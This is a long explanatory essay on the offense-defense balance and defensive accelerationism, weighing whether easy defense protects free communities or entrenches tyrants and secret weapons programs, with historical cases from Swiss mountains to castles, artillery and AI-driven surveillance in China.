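# Defense-Favoring Technology, Entrenched Tyranny and Hidden Weapons Programs

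## Why would easier defense be good for freedom, and what is the objection?

The offense-defense balance is the cost of a given attack compared with the cost of defending against it. Political scientists developed the idea to explain wars between states. According to their theory, as summarized in *Offense, Defense, and War*, a book-length overview of the field, conquest gets easier and war more likely when the offense has the advantage, and the opposite happens when the defense has it.

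More recently, people who worry about artificial intelligence and engineered diseases have taken up the idea. They doubt that anyone can forecast dangerous inventions well or ban them reliably, so they prefer to speed up inventions that help defenders, such as vaccines and secure software. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company or state runs), gave this program its best-known form, defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He thinks a world in which defense is easy will be freer as well as safer.

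The main objection is that a strong defense protects whoever has it. It protects a bad government from the people who would remove it, and a secret weapons program from the people who would find or destroy it.

### The balance as a cost ratio

The Course Correct, a blog with an essay series on misconceptions about the balance, explains it with two invented countries. Countryland wants to seize half of Nationplace's territory, but Nationplace is mountainous, so the attack would cost three times what Nationplace must spend to stop it. The ratio of attack cost to defense cost is therefore 3:1. A ratio above one favors the defender, and a ratio below one favors the attacker. Defense dominance means the ratio is high enough that even a weaker party can hold what it has.

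With the roles reversed, Nationplace is the attacker. It has built its whole army for attack, and Countryland has open borders. Nationplace can try to take half of Countryland's territory for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to stop it, a ratio of 1:6. Neither country has moved or bought new weapons since the first calculation.

The defender's advantage also depends on the attacker's objective. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, Nationplace's small population has to spread out over the whole country and loses that advantage. A third country, Stateground, has long, exposed coasts and would be easy to invade.

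| Attacker | Defender | Objective | Attack cost : defense cost | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace | half the territory | 3:1 | defender |
| Countryland | Nationplace | all the territory | 1:1 | neither |
| Nationplace | Countryland | half the territory | 1:6 | attacker |
| Countryland | Stateground | invasion | 1:2 | attacker |

So a balance is specific to an attacker, a defender and an objective. "The world favors defense" is at best shorthand for many such ratios, some of which may favor offense.

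The Course Correct multiplies the two ratios between a pair of rivals, 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, and concludes that both countries would lean toward attack because the product is below one. The arithmetic supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The product equals the two attack costs multiplied together, divided by the two defense costs multiplied together. If it is below one, at least one country would spend less to attack than to defend, but the other may not. For example, if Nationplace would spend $10 billion either way, Countryland would spend $30 billion to attack or $60 billion to defend, so only Countryland would save money by attacking first. This is still a bad result, because one country has an incentive to attack even though mountains help defend one of the pair.

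Scholars of war define the balance in slightly different ways. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also use a ratio, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, measures the balance by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with comparable resources or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of conquest. He adds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so by "offense dominant" he means only that conquest is easier than usual. He also counts alliances, social structure and military doctrine among the causes of the balance, along with geography and weapons, so a better weapon or wall changes only one of several causes.

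Scholars still disagree about whether all this adds up to one quantity that affects the likelihood of war. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) opens with that question. The debate about freedom mostly doesn't need an answer, because people on either side can state their case in terms of a particular attacker and defender.

### The case for easy defense

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin gave two reasons for preferring a world that favors defense. The first is safety, since fewer people die and societies lose less wealth and time to conflict. The second, which he thinks people underrate, is that open governments that respect freedom survive more easily where attacking them is hard. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) makes the stronger claim that any decentralized, democratic or liberal order "thrives best when defense is easy". Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all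 against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

Easier defense could protect freedom in two ways. First, where attacking is easy, people are afraid and need protection, and Buterin warns that somebody may step in as protector and stay in power permanently. A small community that can defend itself doesn't need such a person. Second, easier defense leaves governments with fewer pretexts for coercion. Buterin argues that secure computers give them less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, and that fast vaccines give them less reason to go after people for spreading a disease.

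Buterin's historical models are Switzerland and Zomia, the stateless highlands of Southeast Asia. He expressly excludes the castles of feudal lords, even though a castle is a very good defense. His claim therefore covers only defense that works without handing more power to a central authority.

Van Evera argues more fully for the safety half of the claim. States with secure borders have less need to seize buffer territory and much less reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose one army outnumbers another by 2 to 1 and a surprise attack would reverse the ratio. If a 1.5-to-1 advantage is enough for conquest, the surprise attack decides which country survives. If defenses are strong enough that conquest takes a 3-to-1 advantage, the attack changes little, because neither army could conquer the other before or after it.

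Van Evera tests the theory on Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789 and ancient China. He finds that it holds up, and that beliefs about the offense-defense balance have even larger effects than the balance itself. Three case studies are modest support for so general a theory, and they cannot isolate the effect of technology because he counts alliances as part of the balance. The political scientist James Fearon argued, to the contrary, that easy conquest should make governments more careful, since a losing state may lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in the historical record who reasoned that way.

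None of this is evidence about freedom. Van Evera studies the causes of war, and Buterin adds the inference that fewer wars would lead to better governments. One of Van Evera's mechanisms complicates that inference. He writes that when conquest is hard, states have less reason to intervene in one another's internal affairs, because a hostile government next door can do them less harm. This helps a small democracy beside an aggressive empire, but it also helps a dictator whose neighbors might otherwise have wanted to remove him.

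### The first argument: a tyranny that no one can remove

Even short-lived totalitarian regimes can do enormous harm. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population in that time, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The same article puts the deaths from the worst totalitarian crimes of the twentieth century in the tens of millions, perhaps over 100 million. A regime that lasted indefinitely could do even more harm.

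Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, and each raises a question of its own.

1. Defensive technology protects rulers at least as well as it protects their subjects. This depends on whom easy defense sheltered in the past, free communities or local lords, and on whom particular technologies shield today.
2. Oppressive governments usually fall to the kind of force that strong defenses would stop, such as a foreign army or a revolt. The record of how tyrannies have ended can confirm or refute this.
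3. Nothing else would bring a well-defended tyranny down, whether the death of the ruler, a quarrel within the elite or slow economic decay. Here the question is whether such a regime could last indefinitely. If it could, its rise would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before.
4. The people who live under it cannot get away. An exit right, meaning a person's effective ability to leave and be admitted somewhere else, might do some of the work of a revolution.

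It follows that a regime which no one can invade or overthrow can oppress without end.

Buterin shares the fear behind this argument. In *My techno-optimism*, he writes that opponents of a regime could once retreat to a distant corner and regroup, but that with AI a totalitarian government might surveil and control the world enough to stay "locked in" forever. In a 2024 interview with the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described how Russia already uses surveillance this way on a smaller scale. The authorities let a protest go ahead, then use street cameras and facial recognition to identify the participants and leaders. Days or months later, the police knock on someone's door at two in the morning.

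A network of cameras is a defensive technology for the Kremlin, since it lowers the cost of defeating a revolt, but for the protester it is a means of attack. The cost ratio still applies once the parties are named. The cameras move the balance between rebels and government toward the government, whoever is defending in the moral sense. A technology is a ruler's shield if it protects those in power, from foreign states or from their own people, and a subject's shield if it protects individuals or small communities, including from their own government. Missile defense around a capital is a ruler's shield. Encryption that the police cannot break is a subject's shield, though a ruler can use it too.

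The distinction also limits the argument. Arresting people, seizing their property and reading their letters are attacks. If defending were much easier than attacking for every pair of opponents, a government would find it hard to oppress anyone, and it would matter far less that nobody could overthrow it. The danger comes from uneven defenses, where rulers are well protected and their subjects are not. An objector therefore has to show that defensive technology tends to arrive unevenly, which makes the first premise the most important of the four.

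Besides showing that tyrannies could last in a world of strong defenses, the objector must show that they would last longer there, or do more harm, than the tyrannies that easy attack brings about. Buterin expects one of those, the rule of a self-appointed protector who takes over because everybody is afraid, to be permanent.

### The second argument: a weapons program that no one can stop

The other argument does not require a tyrant, since it also applies to an ordinary government that feels cornered or a well-funded group with a laboratory. The Course Correct raises the underlying worry that good defenses at home do not let a country neutralize a threat abroad if the adversary's defenses are even better. It adds that a world in which states let rivals build up dangerous capabilities, while relying only on their own defenses, may be a bad one to live in.

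This argument needs five premises, numbered on from the first four.

5. Some governments or groups would build catastrophic weapons in secret even if they had little to fear from attack. Van Evera gives a reason for doubt, since he argues that states hide more when conquest is easy. Whether strong defenses would lead to more secret weapons work or less is therefore an open question.
6. Outsiders can now stop such a program by force, and strong defenses would take that option from them. This turns on what a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring a weapon it does not yet have, can do to a hardened facility deep in rock. If bombs already fail there, better defenses take away little.
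7. Outsiders cannot discover the work unless they watch everyone. The premise fails if dangerous projects depend on choke points, scarce inputs that inspectors can watch without watching the whole population.
8. A state that feels safe behind its defenses will turn inspectors away, because inspection exposes its other secrets. Much depends on whether inspectors can verify compliance without learning those secrets.
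9. The finished weapon gets past everybody else's defenses. Defensive accelerationism is in large part a bet against this premise, and how well its reply holds up depends on the bet.

It follows that an actor whom no one can inspect or strike can build a catastrophic weapon in secret and then use it.

Objectors often leave the ninth premise unstated, but their argument needs it because a hidden weapon would be of little use against well-defended targets. As in the first argument, the problem is uneven defense, since a mountain can protect the laboratory while the cities have no comparable protection.

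The Course Correct continues its story to show how such a gap can open by accident. Countryland spends billions on impenetrable walls along both of its borders. The walls work against Nationplace, and the ratio for an attack on Countryland improves from 1:6 to 1:1. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled highly contagious pathogens for years, and has not used them because the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's walls would now contain the disease, so Stateground can attack without paying for biodefenses it could never afford. The balance between those two countries shifts toward offense, to 1:50. The Course Correct then takes the geometric mean of that figure and the improved 3:1 product for Countryland and Nationplace, which is about 1:4. By this measure, the system as a whole favors attack, even though Countryland only built defenses.

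The 1:50 figure is invented, and the author concedes that nobody has settled how to add up balances across a system, or whether averaging is the right method. The walls would do no harm if people still crossed the border in large numbers, or if Countryland allied with Stateground. Still, the story does show that a defense against one kind of attack can make another kind more attractive, and that a planner who asks only whether walls are "defensive" will miss this.

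The two arguments call for remedies that can work against each other. The most direct way to prevent secret weapons work is to watch people so closely that nobody can hide a laboratory. Buterin cites a hypothetical in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret in real time. A government with that system could find hidden laboratories, but it could also find every dissident long before a revolt began.

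## Has easy defense in the past protected free communities or local lords?

Easy defense has protected both free communities and local lords. Mountains helped Swiss villagers keep Habsburg armies out, and castles helped medieval barons defy their kings and plunder the peasants nearby. The case against easy defense rests on the premise that defenses protect rulers at least as well as their subjects. To judge that premise, one has to explain why the same military advantage led to such different governments.

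### Mountains

Buterin's main example in *My techno-optimism* is Switzerland, where the cantons (the member states) hold much of the power and voters decide major questions by referendum. He credits the country's survival to clever politics and its terrain. At Morgarten in 1315, men from the forest cantons trapped an army of Habsburg knights on a narrow road between a lake and a steep slope, where the horses could not charge. But the Swiss later beat armored cavalry on easier ground, using tight formations of men with long pikes, so the mountains were only part of their defense.

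Swiss freedom also had limits. In Uri and Schwyz, the adult men governed through open-air assemblies, but a small circle of families ran Bern. Until 1798, several cantons also ruled conquered districts, including most of what is now Ticino, and gave their people no say in the confederation. The dukes of Savoy, in the western part of the same Alps, stopped summoning their representative estates in the sixteenth century and ruled without them. Rule was harsher in Albania, one of Europe's most mountainous countries, where Enver Hoxha built well over 100,000 concrete bunkers and ran one of the continent's most repressive governments for four decades.

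Buterin's other mountain example is Zomia, political scientist James C. Scott's name for the uplands between Vietnam and northeastern India. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that many hill people descend from lowlanders who fled taxes, conscription and slavery in the rice-growing kingdoms. Those kingdoms depended on grain that ripened all at once, in fields that tax collectors could easily find. Hill farmers grew scattered root crops, which they could leave in the ground, and moved away when officials came too close.

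Scott limits his argument to the period before about 1950, because roads and aircraft have since let governments reach the hills. Some hill societies were far from free. In the Liangshan mountains of Sichuan, a Nuosu aristocracy kept slaves until the 1950s, and the terrain protected these slaveholders from Chinese officials.

### Seas

Water can protect a country much as mountains do. The historian Sarah Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, argues that countries with dangerous neighbors on their land borders put their resources into armies, and that despots there exaggerate foreign threats to justify repression. In the Napoleonic Wars, the sea and a dominant navy protected Britain, so it could concentrate on trade and didn't need a large, expensive army that might stage a coup.

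This gives a plausible reason why a moat might help freedom as well as safety. An army that guards a border can also march on the capital or occupy a rebellious province, while a fleet is much worse at doing either.

Still, being surrounded by sea doesn't by itself determine whether a country trades or conquers, or how its rulers treat their subjects. In Paine's own account, Japan was an island country throughout, yet it prospered by trading, seized an empire on the Asian mainland in the 1930s, and went back to trading after its defeat. Earlier, the Tokugawa shoguns used Japan's isolation to control their subjects, and from 1635 they forbade Japanese people to leave the country on pain of death.

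Paine's maritime powers also have several advantages at once, so it is hard to credit the sea alone. In a lecture transcribed by The Singju Post, she lists six requirements for such a power: a broad ocean that prevents quick invasion, good internal transport, reliable access to the sea, a dense coastal population, a population involved in commerce, and a government with stable institutions. If a country needs stable institutions to qualify as a maritime power, the fact that maritime powers are well governed is weak evidence that the ocean made them so. Buterin's version has a similar problem, since he attributes the success of Switzerland and the island states to easy trade combined with difficult invasion.

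The protection may not last, either. In *The end of maritime power*, the economist John Quiggin (2024) agrees that the maritime-continental distinction is important but disputes the conclusions Paine draws from it. He thinks the era of maritime dominance is over, mainly because ships are an old technology.

### Castles

Buterin says the castle is not his model, but a fair test of his historical claim has to include it because it was the best defensive technology in Europe for several centuries.

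Castles spread because kings could not defend all their territory. Vikings came up the rivers and Magyar horsemen raided hundreds of miles from their base in Hungary, while royal authority in much of western Europe was collapsing. Local lords organized the defense and kept the fortresses. By 1154, England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones. A castle only had to hold out for a few months, and a very small garrison could do that.

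Desierto and Koyama (2026) argue in *Castles* that private castles made kings keep their promises, though historians have usually treated such castles as a sign of weak government. In the paper's model, a baron has resources worth *e*, of which his castle and everything it shelters are worth *c*. He pledges all of *e* to the king in return for a share of the realm. No court can enforce the bargain, so the king may be tempted to cut the baron's share later. The baron can then rebel, but he can take back only *c*, the part he can defend.

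Suppose *e* is 12 and *c* is 8. A king who cheats this baron loses resources worth 8 and has less to fight with if another baron resists him. If the baron had no castle, *c* would be zero and the king would lose nothing by cheating. More valuable castles therefore give the king more reason to honor his agreements, which makes it safer for other barons to join him. Desierto and Koyama conclude that private castles should lead to larger realms and fewer rebellions.

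Some of the historical record supports the idea that castles helped barons restrain kings. The share of castles in royal hands shows no systematic rise in England, France or Castile between 1088 and 1500, although under the state-building story strong kings should have confiscated them. Desierto and Koyama also used data on all the English barons at the time of the 1215 revolt against King John, which produced Magna Carta, and found that a baron was more likely to rebel if rebels in his family network held more castles. Relatives often share grievances and enemies, though, which might explain part of the correlation.

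The model has only two kinds of player, the king and the barons. Peasants appear, if at all, as part of the resources a castle shelters. So Desierto and Koyama describe a real restraint on the king, but we can learn little from it about how most people lived.

The medievalist Thomas Bisson's work suggests that many peasants under local lords lived badly. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, he describes Catalonia between 1020 and 1060 as undergoing "a terrifying collapse of public justice" while lords coerced an intimidated peasantry. The name Catalonia probably meant "land of castellans." According to a review of his book *The Crisis of the Twelfth Century* in the London Review of Books, Catalan peasants in the later twelfth century petitioned their count about castle commanders who murdered, robbed and tortured them.

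These sources are biased. Petitioners had reason to make their enemies look as bad as possible, and Desierto and Koyama point out that the clerics who wrote the chronicles tended to favor kings over nobles. But even if petitioners exaggerated, a peasant with a complaint against the lord of a castle had few places to take it.

Desierto and Koyama borrow their central idea from Scott, who calls a society "legible" when officials can see and measure it well enough to tax it. Hills made farmers illegible to the rice kingdoms, and castle walls made a baron's wealth illegible to his king. Both defenses kept the central government out, but hills could protect the farmers themselves, while castles protected barons who took food from farmers.

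### What siege artillery changed

Before cannon, tall, thin walls kept soldiers and most projectiles out of towns, and sieges of walled cities usually failed. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, report that most of the cities that fell in this period fell to revolts inside the walls. A town generally needed the local lord's permission to build a wall, because a wall could also protect the town against him and make it easier to rebel.

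Artillery ended this arrangement over roughly 75 years. Charles VII of France used large guns in the 1430s and 1440s to retake towns from the English, and Ottoman guns breached the walls of Constantinople in 1453. In 1464, Bamburgh became the first castle in England to fall to cannon.

What happened next depended on who had the guns. England and France are the closest thing to a matched pair in this history, since both had strong nobles and got the new weapons in the same century.

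In England, many nobles owned artillery, so neither the king nor the great lords could rely on old walls. The country went through decades of rebellion and civil war. Desierto and Koyama counted 3 pitched battles among the 60 engagements of the war that followed Magna Carta, and 20 among the 54 engagements of the Wars of the Roses. When Henry VII invaded in 1485, he took the throne without conducting a siege.

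The French crown kept the artillery largely to itself. When a league of princes rebelled in 1465, Louis XI brought a siege train that needed 1,200 horses and took the castle of Gannat in one day. Royal spending on gunpowder rose from 20,000 livres in 1442 to 500,000 in 1544. The crown's subjects paid for this through heavier taxes, and after 1500 France developed a centralized state faster than England did.

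So guns broke the lords' independence without giving power to the peasants. The comparison is imperfect because the French monarchy had just won the Hundred Years' War and had more prestige than the English one. Guns also can't explain the whole rise of central government. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018), a summary of work by the historians Joseph Strayer and Brian Downing, dates the first states in England and France to between 1100 and 1300, well before cannons could knock down castles.

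The defense recovered around 1525, when Italian engineers settled on a fortress with low, thick walls and projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along every approach. Attackers again had to starve a city out, which was slow and very expensive. If a defensive advantage were enough to protect small communities, towns and lords should have regained their independence too.

Easy defense mostly did not protect free communities or local lords, because few of them could pay for the new walls. Rome planned a ring of eighteen bastions and gave up in 1542, when the first turned out to cost 44,000 ducats. At that price, all eighteen would have cost 792,000 ducats. Venice, one of the richest states in Italy, had an annual income of 1,150,000 ducats, according to a history textbook from Rebus Community. Siena built modern fortifications against Florence in the 1550s, but it had too little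 money left to hire enough soldiers to man them, and it soon surrendered.

Mangini and Petroff argue that states grew partly to solve the problem of who pays for shared defenses. A fortress on the border also protects the cities behind it, so those cities would like someone else to pay for it. The border city has no reason to spend more than its own safety requires, and a rich inland city may prefer to build its own walls. A state can force its cities to contribute, which an alliance can't easily do with its members.

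They test this with data on the fortifications of more than 6,000 European towns and cities. Before gunpowder, defenses were spread fairly evenly through the interior of each territory, and towns near limestone, the main building material, were more likely to build new walls. Fortifications that could resist artillery clustered near borders, and towns near limestone were no more likely than others to build them. This is the pattern we would expect if governments with large budgets were choosing the sites. It is weaker evidence that the fortresses created those governments, since a state that had grown for other reasons would also fortify its border.

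In 1629, Louis XIII of France defeated the French Protestants, who had held their own fortified towns. He then tore down fortresses in the interior, removing his subjects' defenses, while building others on the frontier to strengthen the defense of France.

### Does it matter more who can afford the weapon?

Europe thus had strong defenses both before cannon and after the bastion, but the earlier ones benefited lords and towns, while the later ones benefited large states. The price of the equipment can explain that difference, but the offense-defense balance can't.

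In his essay *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers inherently tyrannical, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades inherently democratic. His best example was the flintlock musket, which almost any country could make and which he thought made the American and French revolutions possible.

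Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects had lost all power to revolt. He suggested that such an age might be as "horribly stable" as the slave empires of antiquity. This is an early form of the objection to defense dominance. But he was too gloomy about subject peoples. Dozens of colonies, including those of two nuclear powers, won independence in the following decades.

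His rule has other exceptions, as he expected. The Royal Navy was about as expensive as a weapon could be, yet Paine gives it much of the credit for Britain's escape from military rule. Cheap weapons also often failed to bring democracy. *The Military Revolution from a Medieval Perspective* recounts how the Swiss pike and the English longbow had displaced armored cavalry as the most effective force on European battlefields by about 1500. But only the Swiss had anything like popular government then, and most of Europe didn't have it until centuries later.

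A related thesis is that rulers have to give foot soldiers a say where victory depends on having large numbers of them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, gives the standard version, in which trained horsemen in heavy armor suited aristocracies, and gunpowder then shifted the advantage back toward numbers, until a knight could no longer count on putting down a peasant revolt. The essay also gives two competing explanations for the success of democracies: their citizens tolerate higher taxes, and they can change governments without a civil war.

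Readers of the essay raised good objections. One asked where the democracy was during the centuries when pikes, longbows and guns were beating knights. Another argued that Athens depended on well-trained heavy infantry, men with enough property and education to organize, so democracy comes from a large class of skilled soldiers, not from interchangeable peasants. A third credited Athenian democracy to the city's warships, whose rowers came mostly from the middle and lower classes. Athens is a weak test of the theory if its democracy can be evidence for the power of both prosperous infantrymen and poor rowers. In any case, only about 10 to 20 percent of Athens's residents were citizens.

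The sociologist Stanislav Andreski put the thesis in measurable terms. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he defined the military participation ratio as the share of the whole population that takes part in war, and argued that inequality tends to fall as the ratio rises. In a country of one million people, the ratio is 1 percent if the country relies on 10,000 mounted warriors and 10 percent if it relies on a militia of 100,000, which gives the privileged far more armed people to satisfy.

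North Korea is an obvious problem for Andreski's theory. It has more than a million soldiers in a population of about 26 million, a ratio above 4 percent, and its soldiers have no political say. Andreski knew that mass armies could serve autocrats, and he treated the strictness of command as a separate variable. That makes the theory consistent with North Korea, but it also makes the ratio much less useful by itself. Voting rights don't track military service very closely either. Switzerland, with its male militia, kept women out of federal elections until 1971, but many other countries had given women the vote decades earlier without requiring them to fight.

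### How much the cases can show

Buterin chose Switzerland, Zomia and the maritime powers because they illustrate his point. Albania, Liangshan and Tokugawa Japan would illustrate the opposite. Some free countries also have poor natural defenses. Germany overran Denmark in a day in 1940 and the Netherlands in five, and both are now among the freest countries in the world. Their allies contributed a lot to that freedom, which is another reason to doubt that terrain alone decides much.

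Trade is the most serious confounder. Harbors and mountain passes attract merchants, who bring wealth and foreign ideas and form a class with bargaining power. In *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy* (2022), the political scientist John Gerring and colleagues trace modern democracy partly to natural harbors, which they think worked through economic development and openness to the world as well as through the structure of the military. We therefore can't tell from a correlation between coasts and democracy how much of the effect came from being hard to invade.

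The quantitative work on castles and walls comes closer to isolating the effect of military technology, but it measures who rebelled, how armies fought and where governments built, not how free ordinary people were. The historical evidence is enough to refute the idea that strong defenses reliably favor free communities, or that they reliably favor tyrants. It gives only modest support to any other general rule.

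The best candidate is the size of the smallest group that can run the defense.

| Defense | Smallest group that could run it | Who usually held power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight into the hills of Zomia | a household | households and villages |
| Baronial castle | a lord and a small garrison | the lord |
| Swiss pike formation | a large share of a community's men | assemblies or town councils |
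| Athenian fleet | thousands of rowers | male citizens |
| Bastioned fortress | a treasury that can tax a region, and a garrison | whoever controlled the treasury |

Easy defense is most dangerous to a free community when it costs more than an ordinary family can afford but needs so few people that its owner can ignore everybody else. The castle is the clearest example. A household that can protect itself doesn't need a lord, and a defense that needs most of the community gives its members something to bargain with. The number of people needed for defense doesn't explain everything in the table, since the Nuosu slaveholders lived in hills where a household could in principle have fled.

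The count should include only people who can refuse to take part. A North Korean conscript can't, so the size of that army gives its soldiers no leverage. Taxpayers can sometimes refuse. After 1689, the English crown could not pay for its navy without money that Parliament voted, so a weapon no village could afford still required the consent of a fairly large, though wealthy, group. The kings of France paid for their guns with taxes that required much less consent. The Dutch Republic also built bastioned fortresses, but its cities kept so much independence that Delft could stop its rival, The Hague, from building walls.

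## Which defensive technologies protect rulers, and which protect their subjects?

A technology that helps a government against a foreign state may be useless against opposition from its own people, and vice versa. Nuclear weapons deter invaders, but no ruler can sensibly use them on protesters in the capital. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads in 1991, and they did not prevent its breakup that year. Facial recognition helps the police find protesters but does not stop missiles.

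Some technologies can affect both a state's defense against foreign attack and its rulers' control over their subjects. During its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran filtered its internet connections so heavily that international traffic fell by about 90 percent (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, 2026). The government said it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. Whatever the real reason, the filters also blocked foreign services and many of the tools Iranians used to get around censorship.

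Defenses that protect a ruler can also protect the ruler's subjects. Air defenses over Kyiv protect both the Ukrainian government and the city's residents. In a war, such defenses would also save civilians in Pyongyang, but they would make it harder for outsiders to remove the government.

### Who can run it, and who can switch it off?

The table below sorts nine technologies by their usual effect in each contest. For each technology, it also lists how a hostile government can respond and the smallest group that can operate it, which mattered a great deal with castles and pikes.

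| Technology | Against foreign states and other outside threats | Between a government and its own people | Smallest group that can run it | Can the government switch it off or seize it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air and missile defense | protects rulers and subjects | little direct effect | a national military | already controls it |
| Nuclear deterrent | protects rulers, and subjects if deterrence holds | little direct effect | a state | already controls it |
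| National firewall | some protection from hackers | protects rulers | whoever runs the international gateways | already controls it |
| Facial recognition | helps to catch spies | protects rulers | a police department with cameras and identity records | already controls it |
| Encryption | protects anyone who uses it | mainly protects subjects | two people with phones | can ban apps, hack phones or cut the network |
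| Satellite internet | keeps either side online in a war | mainly protects subjects | a household to use it, a large company to run it | can jam it locally and seize terminals |
| Home solar power with a battery | keeps the lights on if power stations fail | some protection for subjects | a household | can seize the panels |
| Vaccines | protect people from disease | little direct effect | usually a factory | can withhold doses, but cannot undo a vaccination |
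| Air filtration | protects people from airborne disease | little direct effect | a household | can seize filters or cut the power |

Most technologies that protect rulers need an organization like an army or a police force, which a government already has. A household or a pair of friends can use most of the technologies that protect subjects, but several of these depend on something larger that a government can reach.

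Encryption is the clearest example of a defensive technology that protects subjects. Two people can install a messaging app for free, and the police generally can't read their messages in transit. But the messages have to be readable on the phones at each end. *Technology is Handing Power Back to Autocrats*, a 2021 opinion piece in New Lines Magazine, describes a six-year spying campaign against Iranian dissidents that the security company Kaspersky uncovered. The spyware could capture photographs, passwords and keystrokes, so encrypting messages in transit didn't protect the dissidents from it. Kaspersky did not directly accuse the Iranian government. A government that can shut down the network can stop the messages without using spyware.

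The same article argues that digital tools help activists but help states more, since a state also has police, courts and an army. This is a good point, because activists who identify a secret policeman can publish his name, but he can put them in prison if he identifies them. The article offers examples rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show how large the state's advantage is.

Solar panels depend less on a network, but many home systems shut off when the grid fails unless they have a battery and a suitable inverter. Vaccines and air filters protect rulers and subjects alike, so they barely affect the contest between a government and its people, except by removing a pretext for emergency powers.

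Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge. He imagines that in 2042 people carry pocket air testers, and any modern medical facility can make a new vaccine from open instructions within weeks. A hospital could then make vaccines without relying on a company with a factory. The air testers are less clearly good for subjects, because thousands of them would share their readings, and a record of who breathed out a virus and where also shows people's movements. Buterin relies on cryptography to stop anyone from using the data for another purpose. If a government forced manufacturers to leave the cryptography out, the network could help it track people.

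### How surveillance protects a ruler

In the Russian method that Buterin described, the police let a protest happen and arrest people later. It works because the size of the crowd no longer protects the people in it. Suppose 10,000 people march and the police have room for 200 prisoners. If officers arrest people at random, each organizer has a 2 percent chance of arrest. If cameras and facial recognition reveal who the 200 organizers are, their chance is close to 100 percent. The police can then keep nearly all the organizers away from the next march without needing more cells.

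Waiting until after a protest to make arrests also helps the police. When they arrest someone at home at night, bystanders have nothing to film and there is no crowd to help the person. Everyone else who marched is left wondering whether they will be next. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he believes Russian forces did the same in the parts of Ukraine they occupied in early 2022, at first allowing protests, then identifying many people and taking some to torture rooms.

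Buterin thinks AI makes this more dangerous by removing an old limit on despots. He cites the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Emperors couldn't watch everyone, so they depended on local officials who followed orders loosely, which left people some practical freedom. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle in the twentieth century, which he thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. But surveillance was still limited by the number of people available to watch. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch some 16 million, or roughly one for every 180.

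AI can automate most surveillance. Buterin pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

The comparison is a little too simple, because OpenAI's customers wanted the service and typed in their own questions, while dissidents try to hide. Rulers will also still need obedient officers to arrest the people a computer flags, as long as their police and soldiers are human. As Buterin concedes, a distant emperor isn't always good for freedom, since local strongmen can rob and oppress people while he isn't looking. Still, he is probably right that the cost of watching each person will fall a lot, and that rulers will benefit from this more than their subjects.

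### Evidence from China

The most careful test of whether such tools prevent unrest is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They combined these with records of nearly three million government purchases, in which they found 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. One police contract in Heilongjiang Province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, close to the province's whole population.

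They first tested whether unrest leads local governments to buy more facial-recognition technology. They compared each prefecture (a city with its surrounding counties) with itself over time, and found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means about 18 more incidents were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts. The average prefecture had only two or three incidents in a quarter, so a few very restless places probably account for much of the result.

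It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. Beraja and his coauthors avoided this problem by using weather, such as rain and thunder, which affects whether people protest on a given day but which the police can't control. If facial recognition deters protest, then weather that usually brings people out should increase protest less where the police have already bought a lot of the technology.

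Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by about 0.69, a quarter less. When the police had bought high-resolution cameras along with the AI, the weather's effect fell by more than half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that recognizing people matters more than filming them.

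Beraja and colleagues found no such effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security, so the explanation probably isn't that well-run or technologically advanced cities have less unrest. But the police didn't buy AI at random, and some other change in policing might have come with it. The basic estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, although it gets somewhat stronger with a full set of controls. The data also come from news reports in a country that censors the news, though Beraja and colleagues found similar levels when they checked their counts against other sources, including Radio Free Asia.

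Even taken at face value, the result shows only that AI weakened one trigger of unrest, not that it keeps the Communist Party in power. The authors say they don't believe AI is yet the main reason for China's stability.

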